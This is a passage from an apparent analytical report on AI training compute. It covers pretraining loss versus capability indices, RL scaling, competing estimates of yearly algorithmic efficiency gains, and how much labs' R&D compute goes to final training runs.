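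These figures are rough. The interval for the smallest Llama 2 model runs from 68 to 103. Meta also used its largest Llama 3.1 model to improve the post-training of the smaller ones, which narrowed the gap between them. The models in each family differed in size but not in the amount of training data, so a compute-optimal increase should have gained somewhat more points. Still, 7 to 19 points for a tenfold increase in pretraining compute is a useful starting point, provided that post-training stays the same.

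### Equal losses, different capabilities

Post-training has not stayed the same. In November 2026 Pachocki published loss figures for OpenAI's models, and in December Kaplan published Anthropic's. The Chinese report by 机器之心 sets the losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Epoch AI's own scores for the same models are close to Anthropic's:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's ECI (interval) |
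|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 (117.9–130.6) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 (139.9–143.8) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 (143.9–148.9) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 (131.4–139.3) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130 (fixed by definition) |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 (129.0–139.1) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 (138.1–143.5) |

The index rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o1 and o3 but scores below both. The three Claude models gained more than 10 points at the same loss.

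The main difference is that o1 and o3 are reasoning models. OpenAI used RL to train them to work through a problem at length before answering, so part of their advantage comes from compute spent when they answer. Epoch AI tested o1 and o3 at their high-effort settings and let Claude 3.7 Sonnet use up to 64,000 tokens for thinking.

Lower loss still helps. GPT-4.5 scores 10 points above GPT-4o without this kind of reasoning, which fits the idea that a better pretrained model is more capable when post-training is similar. Loss fails as a measure of capability when the models being compared have different post-training.

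Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much of the recent progress in open-weight models is not explained by lower loss. For 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, Ivanov measured the loss of each model's pretrained base, corrected it for differences in tokens, and predicted the model's ECI from the loss and the release date. Among models with equal loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress (52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%) came from something other than lower loss.

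A sample of 19 models is too small to show what caused that half. The causes could include better RL, more compute used when answering, or training on the outputs of stronger models. Ivanov also doubts that the figure applies to the leading closed models.

### The two published loss curves

Pachocki's figures cover 13 OpenAI models. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). It changed little over the next three years. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training. In 2026 the loss fell steeply, to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model.

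The loss of Anthropic's models also fell faster in 2026. 机器之心 gives losses of 0.313 for Claude 1 (March 2023), 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.279 for the Sonnet models in the table, 0.250 for Mythos Preview (April 2026) and 0.237 for Fable 5.2. Anthropic's strongest internal model, from November, reached 0.225. That model scores 186.3 on the company's index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2.

Among Anthropic's recent models, those with lower loss usually scored higher. One exception was an internal model from August, which had a lower loss than the released Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but also a lower score (175.8 against 177.4).

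*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), citing Kaplan's article, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each measured loss on their own data and in their own units, so only the shapes of their loss curves can be compared. OpenAI used held-out code from its own codebase. Some text is easier to predict, so the same model would have a lower loss on repetitive code than on poetry. Anthropic's losses are about a third of OpenAI's, but its models don't necessarily predict text three times as well.

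Loss per token also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, each with a total error of 250. If one divides the page into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 1.0 and 1.25. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. The same problem could affect comparisons within OpenAI's curve, because the company changed how it divides text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase notes a concern that the published values may not correct for this.

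Some training choices can raise a model's loss without making it much less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it assigns zero probability to some real text, but it could still be extremely capable. This is one reason a limit on loss would be hard to enforce.

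Both curves plot loss against time, so neither can replace a scaling law. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's curve plotted against training FLOP. Without such a plot, outsiders cannot separate the effect of more compute from the effect of better methods.

Using the exponent from the corrected Hoffmann formula doesn't solve this, because the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code is unknown. The fall from GPT-4o's 0.904 to Astra's 0.761 is equivalent to about 12 times the effective compute if that minimum is 0.5, and about 100 times if it is 0.65.

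### METR and the faster fall in OpenAI's loss

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined OpenAI's figures two days after their release. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's Swedish report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) puts the increase in speed at between fourfold and tenfold, depending on how the trend is fitted.

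Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break at that time. The ECI's earlier break came around April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score then began to rise almost twice as fast, as reasoning models appeared and labs turned to RL. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined and attributes the acceleration to reasoning models.

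METR researchers suggested an explanation on 5 December, in a note that had received less review than the organisation's reports. They think models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, such as a long chain of reasoning. Models that get better at this can score higher on benchmarks while the loss stays the same. The ECI lets models use as many tokens as they need, so its steady rise could come from better use of tokens in some years and better pretraining in others. This fits the o1 and o3 results, but METR presents it as a hypothesis.

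The steep fall may also be a one-off. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong thread, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of research and unused compute at once. If so, the 2026 rate reflects catching up and should not continue. Anthropic's curve gives this view some support, because its loss kept falling while OpenAI's was flat, and the fall later sped up less than OpenAI's did.

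A late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), another LessWrong thread, finds a similar difference in timing. OpenAI's ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. The comment suggests this is because Anthropic adopted large-scale RL for reasoning later. If so, an analyst who extrapolates from either lab's fastest period would mistake the effect of adopting a new method for a permanent rate of growth.

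Critics also question the measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out data, and newer models may do better on code mainly because labs train them on more of it. Ivanov got nearly the same result with code, web text and other data, so measuring on code may make little difference, at least for open models.

### How capability grows with RL compute

RL needs a scaling law of its own. Khatri and colleagues proposed one in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), based on experiments that took more than 400,000 chip-hours in total. Instead of loss, they predicted the pass rate, which is the share of a model's attempts at held-out problems that succeed:

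pass rate = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^s)

R₀ is the pass rate before RL, and R_max is the ceiling it approaches during training. C is the RL compute so far, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and s sets how steep the curve is.

Suppose a model starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 60% and a steepness of 1. It reaches 40% at C_mid, 56% at ten times that compute, and just under 60% at a hundred times. The first tenfold increase adds 16 points and the second only 3. Hoffmann's formula does not level off this quickly, because each tenfold increase in compute removes the same share of the remaining reducible loss.

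Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the next 50,000, which followed the prediction closely. A lab can therefore estimate early in a run whether more RL compute is worth buying, at least for that model and set of problems.

The ceiling depends on the training recipe. Using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write longer answers slowed progress at first but also raised the ceiling, so a recipe that looks worse with little compute can end up better with a lot. Many other changes affected only how quickly the model approached the ceiling.

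The results of RL also depend on the pretrained model. A larger mixture-of-experts model had a higher performance ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model and surpassed its performance with a sixth of the RL compute. Better pretraining makes RL more productive, though nobody outside the labs knows how far this continues. Larsen and colleagues consider it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

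These experiments measured success on problems similar to those in training, mostly in mathematics. They don't show how much a tenfold increase in RL compute adds to a broad index such as the ECI. In an October 2025 essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Toby Ord used OpenAI's charts for its reasoning models to make a rough estimate for leading models. He concluded that it takes about 10,000 times the RL compute to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times the compute when it answers.

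Early gains from RL required little extra compute because labs were using so little for RL. If RL takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL compute adds only about 9% to the total. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies the total by 5.5. The jump from GPT-4o to o3 is therefore a poor guide to the gains from the next tenfold increase.

### Stating a compute requirement

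No single formula currently converts training FLOP into capability, but an analyst can still estimate a range of training compute for a given capability level, such as an ECI of about 137 in early 2025, from models that have already reached it.

1. **Fix the measure and the test conditions.** Use one version of the index, and note how much reasoning the model may do before it answers. A score of 137 on Epoch AI's scale has an uncertainty of several points.
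2. **Find models that reached the level at about the same date.** Epoch AI gives 136.5 to the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 and 138.7 to xAI's Grok 3. Most of each model's interval overlaps with the other's. DeepSeek reported enough to calculate 3.3 to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining, while Epoch AI puts Grok 3 at over 10^26, at least 27 times as much.
3. **Treat the cheapest credible run as evidence of what is sufficient.** Grok 3 shows what xAI spent, not what the capability required. DeepSeek's lower figure applies to a lab with the same methods and data, and it leaves out the cost of the R1 models whose outputs V3 learned from.
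4. **Extrapolate if no model has reached the target.** To gain 8 points through pretraining alone, at 7 to 19 points per tenfold increase, DeepSeek would have needed about 3 to 14 times the compute, or roughly 1 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP.
5. **Check whether post-training offers a cheaper way.** DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 144.7 in September 2025, about 8 points higher. DeepSeek built it on the same base with less than a fifth more pretraining, so the estimate in step 4 was several times too high.
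6. **State the range with its date and recipe.** For this example: "In March 2025, an ECI of about 137 took 3 to 4 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining with DeepSeek's methods and the outputs of its R1 models. Labs with other recipes used up to 30 times as much or more." The date is essential because the compute needed for a fixed capability falls every year.

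## Allowing for better algorithms and data

Labs keep improving the design of their models, their training procedures and their data. If this cuts the compute needed for a fixed capability by a factor of g a year, then:

compute needed after t years = compute needed now / g^t

Published estimates of g, the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year, range from about 3 to about 60 for language models. The requirement halves every seven or eight months at the low end of that range and every two months at the high end. Researchers usually call this decline "algorithmic progress", although better data accounts for a large part of it.

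### Catch-up and frontier efficiency

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) made an early measurement of how little compute it took to train an image classifier to the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. By 2019 the requirement had fallen by a factor of 44, or a factor of about 1.7 each year. Chips improving at the rate of Moore's law would have become 11 times as efficient over the same period.

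This measures catch-up, meaning how little compute a lab needs to match a capability that someone has already reached. Frontier efficiency is how much further a leading lab gets with the same compute because its methods and data have improved. To measure it, researchers have to estimate how an older method would have performed with more compute than anyone gave it, usually by extrapolating from models trained the same way at different sizes.

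Catch-up is likely to be faster than improvement in frontier efficiency. A follower knows that the capability is achievable, can adopt published methods, and may be able to train on a stronger model's outputs. The catch-up rate helps predict when a rival with few chips will match today's models. Frontier efficiency matters more for whether a lab under a compute cap can keep improving on its best model.

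### Threefold a year: pretraining from 2012 to 2023

The most widely cited estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, with results on standard collections of text such as Wikipedia articles. They then adapted Hoffmann's scaling law so that each parameter and each training token counts for more as the years pass:

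N_eff = N × e^(p(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(q(Y − Y₀))

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, Y the year of publication and Y₀ a reference year. The fitted rates p and q describe how quickly labs learned to get more out of parameters and data. Because compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows at the rate p + q.

In the preferred version of the formula, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3.

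The estimate covers only pretraining, so it leaves out gains from RL and other post-training. It also cannot separate better data from better use of the same data. From 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold, but Ho and colleagues found no gain of even 10,000-fold between actual models in their dataset.

The method also assumes that all labs have equally good techniques at any one time. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this could badly bias the result in either direction. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

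### Sixfold a year: models that set capability records

For *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind used the capability score behind the ECI instead of pretraining loss. They related it to compute with this formula:

C = k × ln(F) + b

C is a model's capability and F is its training compute in FLOP. The slope k measures how much capability extra compute adds, and b reflects the quality of the methods and data.

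1. They estimated k from Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, with four models in each. The average was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability.
2. They used this k to calculate b for other models, leaving out those they knew to be distilled. Among models that set a capability record on release, b rose by 0.297 a year.
3. They converted this rise into a compute saving: e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

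GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are 0.84 units apart on the paper's scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so one unit equals about 24 ECI points. A lab that never increased its training compute would therefore gain roughly 7 ECI points a year. The frontier as a whole gained about 13 points a year, so on these figures better methods and data produced slightly more than half the progress.

The result depends heavily on k. The yearly gain is 5 with the k from the Llama family, 4 with Llama 2's and 20 with Llama 3.1's. Llama 3.1 has the lowest k, so less of the improvement between models is attributed to extra compute and more to better methods.

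The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but could not explain it. The largest model was used to improve the smaller ones in post-training, which is a likely cause because it would raise their scores without adding to their measured compute. The fourfold and fivefold results therefore deserve more weight. Across the three families, the 95% intervals run from no gain to a fiftyfold gain.

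The estimated yearly gain also depends on which models the researchers follow, because a lab can set a capability record by spending a lot of compute on mediocre methods. When they followed the models with the highest b instead of the record-setters, the gain rose from about 6 to about 9, with estimates from 3 to 40.

### Sixtyfold a year: matching a level already reached

The highest estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that also appeared on LessWrong. It covers models released from 2023 to 2025 and includes gains from post-training and distillation. Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI and capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. The calculation has three steps:

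1. Choose a score, such as 20, and find the first model to reach it.
2. Find each later model that reached the score with less training compute than any model before it.
3. Fit a line through these models, with the date on one axis and the logarithm of compute on the other. Its slope gives the yearly gain for that score.

Scher repeated this for a series of scores. The median gain was 16-fold a year. An average of the slopes, weighted towards scores with better data, gave 57-fold, which Scher rounds to 60 in the title. Scher's overall judgement was lower, at about 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

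Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba show how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability can fall. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. About seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed it after training with about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly one-eleventh as much. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, and it wrote about seven times as many tokens to complete the index. These longer outputs offset part of the compute saved in training.

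### The dispute over Grok 3 and Llama 3.1

In the LessWrong comments, Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, objected that the result depended largely on two models. Many people believe that xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If such a model is the first to reach a capability level, the next lab to match it will seem to have made a great advance in efficiency, even if its methods are ordinary. Shah suggested giving separate rates for catching up with Grok or Llama and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

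Grok 3 was the first model in the data to score 45. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less compute, according to Epoch AI's estimates. The field had not become several times more efficient in a week. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a similar example, in which GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the compute. Treating that difference as a month of progress would imply an efficiency gain of more than 200 million-fold a year.

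In reply, Scher repeated the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44, and the median stayed at 16. Shah accepted that the two models were not the main cause, but still thought the method overestimated progress. Newer models are more likely to have been trained to do well on the benchmarks or to have seen the test questions, and they use more compute when they answer. The yearly gains for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, which Shah took as a sign that the method was unreliable.

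By the end, Scher and Shah held similar views. Both thought that threefold a year was too low an estimate for catch-up. Scher expected the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a model from September 2025, to fall 20-fold by September 2026, and Shah expected it to fall about 13-fold.

Scher's published results give two more reasons to prefer a rate well below 60. Without the score of 45, the average falls from 57 to about 25. The lines for scores from 30 to 45 also each cover less than nine months, which is too short to establish a yearly rate. The line for a score of 20, which starts with GPT-4 in March 2023, covers 28 months and gives a gain of about 9-fold a year.

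### Why the estimates differ

| Source | Models compared | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Published models, 2012–2023; pretraining only | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Models that set capability records, from 2023 | 6 | 1–50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Models with the best methods and data, from 2023 | 9 | 3–40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Cheapest models at each capability level | 10 (median) | 2–400 |
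| MIRI | Cheapest models at each capability level, 2023–2025 | 16 (median), 57 (weighted average) | 2–30,000 |

The ranges in the bottom two rows show the spread between capability levels, while those in the other rows show statistical uncertainty.

The threefold figure leaves out post-training, which accounts for much of the gap between it and the higher figures. Epoch AI cites an informal figure from Anthropic of threefold a year for post-training alone, though Anthropic gave no reasoning for it. If pretraining and post-training each improved threefold a year and the gains multiplied, the total would be ninefold a year.

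Most of the remaining difference comes from the choice of models. The catch-up method keeps only the model trained with the least compute at each capability level, so it selects distilled models and any model whose compute Epoch AI has underestimated. In early versions of the analysis, a couple of wrong compute estimates raised the result to around 200-fold. The researchers who estimated the sixfold figure also tried the catch-up method and got a median of 10, but they considered it less reliable than their main method.

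Some other evidence supports the lower figures. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a study of the prices users pay for AI models, which attributed a threefold yearly gain to better algorithms after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition. But the study measured the cost of running models, so its result may not apply to training.

Anson Ho, a lead author of both the threefold and the sixfold estimates, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. Ho's best guess, including post-training, was about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. Tenfold is a reasonable central figure for catch-up. None of the estimates covers 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster, so the current rate could be higher.

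### What a 10^26 FLOP capability would cost in two years

If a capability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, completing the run in 90 days would take about 32,500 H100 chips at 40% utilisation in BF16. The table shows how much compute the same capability would take to train later, and how many chips could complete that run under the same conditions.

| Yearly gain | Compute after one year | Compute after two years | H100s needed after two years |
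|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 900 |
| 10 | 10^25 | 10^24 | 325 |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 9 |

With a threefold gain from better algorithms and data, training a model with this capability would still require a large cluster in two years. With a sixfold gain, a cluster like the one DeepSeek used for V3, which had 2,048 chips, could train the model in about six weeks. With a sixtyfold gain, nine chips would be enough, and no limit on chips could stop a determined rival from getting the capability.

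The sixtyfold row is hard to believe. Two years of sixtyfold annual gains would cut the compute needed by a factor of 3,600, so a lab could match a model that took 10^26 FLOP with a third of the compute Meta used for its smallest Llama 2 model in 2023. The longest reliable line in Scher's data shows much slower progress. The rates from 3 to 10 are better supported over this period, but they still leave the compute a rival would need uncertain by a factor of ten.

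### Better data or better models

If most of the gain comes from better data, a lab that obtains a good dataset gets much of the benefit without redesigning its models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested how much of the gain comes from data and how much from model recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public recipe and a public dataset typical of that year, then trained small models on combinations of the two, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 data, using up to 10^19 FLOP.

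The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The earliest dataset, OpenWebText, held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The 2025 dataset, UltraFineWeb, held text that a trained filter had selected from the whole web as most likely to improve a model. Pretraining loss can't be compared between models trained on different text, so Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

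At 10^19 FLOP, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were largely independent, since adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. Together they cut the compute needed about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, which is lower than the usual estimate for pretraining.

Patel and Han doubt that the same split applies to large models. A small model has little capacity, so poor text displaces something more useful, but a large model can absorb a lot of mediocre text and still learn from the good parts. Strict filtering also leaves so little text that a lab training a frontier model would have to repeat it dozens of times, which gives worse results than a larger dataset of lower average quality.

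They also think the experiment undervalues work on models. Much of that work made very large training runs possible, for instance by keeping them stable or fitting them into the chips' memory. Small runs don't have these problems, so solving them appears to save no compute. The experiment also did not test text generated by other models, although labs now use such text widely.

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), an earlier essay by Beren Millidge, reached a similar conclusion from different evidence. It notes that the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each earned about $1 billion a year, mostly from large AI labs. It also suggests that the older Llama 2 is probably better than the newer Qwen3 at predicting internet spam and badly formatted web pages. Newer training data leaves out much of this material in favour of tasks people care about. Some of the measured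 gain in efficiency may therefore come from narrowing what a model learns.

### Gains that grow with scale

The calculations so far assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found evidence against this while looking for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025).

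The researchers first trained small models with and without particular improvements. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, they cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, including the savings from replacing an LSTM, an older type of network, with a modern transformer. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better ways of dividing text into tokens raised the total to only about 76-fold.

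They then compared LSTMs and transformers of different sizes. An LSTM reads text in order and carries a running summary forward. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses attention to look back at earlier tokens directly. The reducible loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and C^(−0.093) for transformers, where C is training compute. The compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer therefore grows as the transformer's compute to the power 0.093 / 0.067, or about 1.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute requires about a 24-fold increase in the LSTM's.

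In the experiments, the transformer's advantage was 8-fold at one level of loss and 29-fold at a lower one. It was about 350-fold when extrapolated to the compute of typical notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data contributed another factor of 3.7 at that scale, and more in larger runs. With smaller improvements included, the total was 3,360-fold. The transformer and the 2022 correction, whose benefits both depend on scale, account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

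These totals are uncertain because Gundlach and colleagues used at most about 10^18 FLOP per experiment and extrapolated over several orders of magnitude. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold, even when the fitted curves match the experiments at 10^16 FLOP. The transformer and the 2022 correction still account for most of the gain in each case.

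Algorithmic gains that grow with compute favour large labs. Suppose a new method has the same advantage in scaling slope as the transformer had over the LSTM, and gives a lab with 10^26 FLOP the effective compute of 10^27. A lab with 10^24 FLOP would get an effective compute of only about 1.7 × 10^24 from the same method, so the gap between the two labs would grow from 100-fold to about 600-fold. A small lab may also miss the method's value, because the advantage is hard to see without a large experiment.

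Scale-dependent gains also complicate the yearly rate. If labs keep increasing compute, measured efficiency relative to an old method rises every year even when nobody invents anything. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the efficiency of a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers, assuming the mixture-of-experts saving is constant.

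A lab that cannot increase its training compute should therefore expect slower gains than the historical trend. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach study. As training compute grew from 2017 to 2025, efficiency doubled about every 7 months. At a constant 10^18 FLOP, it doubled about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain came from the switch to transformers. Two other studies that Forethought cites suggest that the saving from mixture-of-experts also grows with scale, which would make the difference larger.

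Data filtering may help small training runs most. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrank as compute grew, until it was best not to filter at all. If this holds for frontier models, the 12-fold gain that Patel and Han measured is partly an advantage for labs with little compute.

Recent models also show that large gains are possible without more compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on the MMLU test, and Epoch AI calculates from this a yearly gain of 2- to 5-fold. Scale-dependent gains in pretraining therefore may not keep small labs behind, especially when those labs can use better data and post-training. Forethought thinks that gains from post-training probably depend on scale too, because a model learns little from RL until it can solve some of the problems, but the evidence is not conclusive.

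## Adding the compute a lab uses outside the final run

DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 leaves out the research that came before the final run. A lab that wants to reach a given capability has to pay for such research or get the results from someone else. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs of released models took between about a tenth and a quarter of R&D compute spending at three labs.

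### What the other chips do

The table lists the main uses of compute outside the final run and shows whether a lab could skip each one if it only wanted to match an existing model.

| Use | What the chips do | Could a lab that only wants to match a model drop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Test ideas on models of various sizes before the lab commits to a final run | Much of it, if the leader's methods are public or easy to infer |
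| Failed and unreleased runs | Train models that never reach customers | Some, because proven methods fail less often |
| Synthetic data | Write or filter training text with other models | Some, if a stronger model can supply the text |
| RL attempts | Generate and grade attempts at tasks | Only those in trial runs |
| Evaluation | Test models during and after training | No, because the lab has to know whether it has matched the target |
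| Internal AI agents | Write code and run experiments for researchers | Yes, but its staff would have more to do |
| Serving customers | Answer customers' requests | Yes, if it can do without the revenue |

RL attempts are easy to count twice. Denain and Wu treat both the pretraining and the post-training of a released model as its final run, so the model's FLOP total already includes the attempts used to train it. Only attempts made in trial runs count as research compute.

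Some chips do none of these jobs. In Larsen and Dean's example, 7% of a company's compute is idle because the chips are spares, out of service or newly installed. Another 4% runs classifiers that check customers' requests for misuse. These percentages are illustrative rather than measured.

### Spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai

The three labs in Denain and Wu's comparison are OpenAI and two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which is also known as Zhipu.

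| Lab | Period | R&D compute | Final runs | Final runs' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | about $480 million | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | about $27 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | about $32 million | 22.6% |

OpenAI's R&D figure comes from documents that the company shared with investors in September 2024 and journalists later saw. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed it was spread over two years, which puts actual research spending in 2024 at $2 billion. The documents used projections for the last quarter of the year.

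The cost of OpenAI's final runs is less certain. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low values together give about $130 million, and the high values about $1.2 billion. Even the higher figure is less than a quarter of OpenAI's R&D compute spending, so the finding that most of the money went to work other than final runs is fairly secure.

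MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending in the documents for their Hong Kong stock market listings in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared this spending with the cost of training the models each company released about a quarter later, because a lab pays for a model's development some months before release. They converted each model's estimated FLOP into dollars, assuming 15% to 35% utilisation for pretraining and lower utilisation for RL.

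Z.ai's disclosure covers only the compute it bought from other companies. Including the hardware it owns would make the final runs' share smaller. MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model that cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12.2% figure is a lower bound because MiniMax's total still includes the research behind those models.

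Nobody outside the companies has measured the remaining 77% to 90% directly. Denain and Wu calculated it by subtracting the final runs from the total, so it includes experiments, synthetic data generation, unreleased models and any other R&D. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes it as mainly experiment compute, which is plausible, but no lab has published a breakdown that would confirm this.

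The shares also measure spending rather than operations. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If the final run takes 10% of the chip-hours and the other work achieves half the final run's utilisation, the final run performs about 18% of the operations. A limit on chips restricts chip-hours, so the share of spending is a better guide to its effect than the share of operations.

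### How much research a follower can skip

A lagging lab should need fewer experiments than a leading one, because it can copy proven methods and train on a leading model's outputs. For this reason, Denain and Wu expect lagging labs to use a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs.

MiniMax fits this prediction. Anthropic has accused it of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude, more than either of the other two labs it accused. Z.ai does not clearly fit, because its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because there are only three labs and wide uncertainty about each.

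Other teams can sometimes copy a breakthrough quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several labs released their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that one of these, DeepSeek's R1, took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and its speculative estimate for o1 is 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

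*Keeping up with the GPTs* nevertheless argues that imitation has not removed the need for experiments, since MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on them than on final runs. But the two companies may also have been trying to improve on the leaders' methods, so their spending doesn't show how much copying alone requires. A lab that only wanted to copy might manage with less. A lab that wants to overtake the leader has less room to cut experiments, because new methods need testing. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the discovery of new methods as a product of research labour and R&D compute.

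### Anthropic's figures for 2026

More recently, Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing showed that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Most of it went to R&D, and less than a third to serving customers. OpenAI's split in 2024 was similar, with $5 billion for R&D and $1.8 billion for running its models.

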